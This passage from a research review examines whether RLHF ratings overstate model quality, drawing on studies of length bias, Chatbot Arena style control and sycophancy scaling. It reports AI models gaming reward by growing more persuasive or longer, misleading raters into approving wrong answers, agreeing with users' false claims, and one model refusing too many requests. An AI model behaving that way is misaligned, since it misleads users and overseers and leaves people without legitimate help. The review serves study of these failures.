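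In the LessWrong version of the critique *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long document. Many raters do lack that time, but this doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the document it is asked about.

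The evaluators approved more wrong answers, so the human results are still evidence that raters can be fooled. But those results come from a policy that had little chance to earn reward by being right, so they probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. The rerun also suggests how model size could matter. If a policy can find the correct answer, a reward model that can check it will push the policy towards accuracy, but a policy too weak to find the answer can earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive.

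### Longer answers

A rater may also mistake a longer answer for a better one. In the 2020 summarization study, length explained about a third of RLHF's advantage at 6.7B. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three datasets, and length explained a larger share of the rise in reward on all three. The study grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the rise came from a shift towards longer answers.

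They also trained policies without any human preferences, using a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − | length/L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length, L. The win rates below are against the SFT model.

| Dataset | Tokens per answer, SFT → PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
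| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored content therefore worked about as well as one learned from preferences. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of people, and they may favor long answers. But they did not prefer answers for length alone. When the researchers picked the longest of eight SFT answers, it won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policies from lengthening their answers with repetition, so the policies added more description instead.

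The reward models caused most of the problem. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with response length, and it predicted 61.5% of preferences correctly. After the researchers balanced the training data for length, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, so the original model had evidently learned little besides length.

Singhal and colleagues used only one policy size, but their results suggest that the effect of length depends on how long a model's answers are before PPO. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, and length explained the smallest share of the gain from PPO. If small SFT models write shorter answers than large ones, they can gain more from writing longer ones, and their ratings will rise further without an equal rise in quality.

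### Style and the smaller models in a family

Chatbot Arena offers evidence on style from models of different sizes. Its users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the site ranks the models by those votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators tried to separate style from content by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

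Here β is a model's strength after the adjustment, z is the set of style differences between two answers, and γ is the weight of each difference. The four style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The adjustment divides each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had eight times the weight of lists, the next strongest feature.

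The table shows how ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for all four features. Each pair lists the larger model first.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 4 |

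In all three families, the smaller model fell more than the larger one on both sets of prompts. The smaller models' popularity seems to have depended more on length and formatting. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a researcher who read through GPT-4o mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that GPT-4o mini used many lists and line breaks and that Claude refused too many requests. Some of GPT-4o mini's wins were therefore due to its formatting or Claude's refusals rather than to ability.

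This is the most direct evidence that ratings overstate the quality of small models, but it has several weaknesses. Many scores are close together, so a small change in a model's score can move it many places in the ranking. The companies haven't published the models' parameter counts. All the models had been through post-training, so the ranks don't show how much of each model's appeal came from RLHF. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality from the scores, since a worked explanation is longer than a bare answer and often better. LMSYS mentions this problem, which also affects Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method to the tone of answers.

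### Agreement with the user

A model can also get better ratings through sycophancy, which means agreeing with people even when they are wrong. This matters most when the rater and the user are the same person, as in Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's conversations. InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so an answer that flattered the user was less likely to flatter the rater. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's published comparisons were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

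The claim that larger models are more sycophantic comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that sycophancy rose with size in that work, and that RLHF didn't reduce it and sometimes increased it. The evidence was therefore clearer for an effect of size than for an effect of RLHF.

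Wei and colleagues found the same trend with size in Google's PaLM models. They had a user state a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the model a question on that topic and counted how often it picked the answer matching the user's view. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which is supervised training on tasks phrased as instructions, raised it by 26.0% in the 8B model. None of this training was RLHF. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's view.

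Most of these questions had no correct answer, but the instruction-tuned models also agreed with false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user agreed with them. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest rejected nearly all of the false sums.

Newer studies don't confirm that sycophancy generally rises with model size, and several find the opposite. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models from four families on about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. Larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user's suggestion was also wrong. Wording mattered a great deal, and average accuracy fell from 57% to 28% when the user wrote "we think" before a wrong answer.

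Results from other tests are mixed:

- *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance to sycophancy grew with size in Alibaba's Qwen models. But two 4B models from different generations scored 13.1 and 6.4 on its measure, so the training recipe mattered as well.
- *SyPS* (2026) found that a 70B Llama model was the least sensitive to social cues, while models between 7B and 14B varied widely.
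- Among small models that read images, sycophancy fell steeply with size in *SycoPhantasy* (2026). In *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025), it rose with size in most of the image-reading models tested.
- On hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint in 8 of 100 cases and the much weaker GPT-3.5 in none, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026). On easier problems, however, GPT-3.5 did so 24% to 32% of the time.

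Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Larger models are more likely to have learned a given fact, which helps them reject false claims but not political opinions. That doesn't explain why instruction-tuned PaLM models accepted incorrect sums, so newer training methods have probably also changed the trend with model size.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy rose with the number of comparisons used for DPO, and that it took at least 75,000 to match the fully trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Whether they are overrepresented depends on the reward model and the starting model, so RLHF could make a large model more sycophantic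 with one set of comparisons and less so with another. None of these newer studies measures how much agreement adds to human ratings at different model sizes, so they can't show whether flattery inflates large models' gains more than small ones'.

### Evidence that the ratings track quality

OpenAI's labelers agreed with researchers, and with one another, far more often than they would by chance. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The ratings therefore don't reflect the quirks of a few people. But agreement can't rule out errors that most people make. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced and well paid for accuracy, and RLHF still increased the error rate of at least 71% of them in each setting.

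Tests that don't depend on anyone's preference are a better check. Training on Anthropic's comparisons improved the large models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with size. Hou and colleagues' policies solved more mathematics problems after RLHF, although their reward model was trained partly on labels for correct answers. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, a general reward model based on human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once it and the policy were given the passage. So preference training can make models more accurate as well as more appealing. But these tests don't show how much of a rise in ratings comes from accuracy, or whether that share differs between small and large models.

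Wen and colleagues' method could test whether human ratings mean the same for small and large models. A developer would take SFT and RLHF models of several sizes, have raters judge their answers under the usual time limits, and compare the judgments with known correct answers. The original study took 150 hours of human evaluation for three settings at one size. Repeating it at four sizes would take about 600 hours, compared with the 20,000 hours of human feedback used for InstructGPT.
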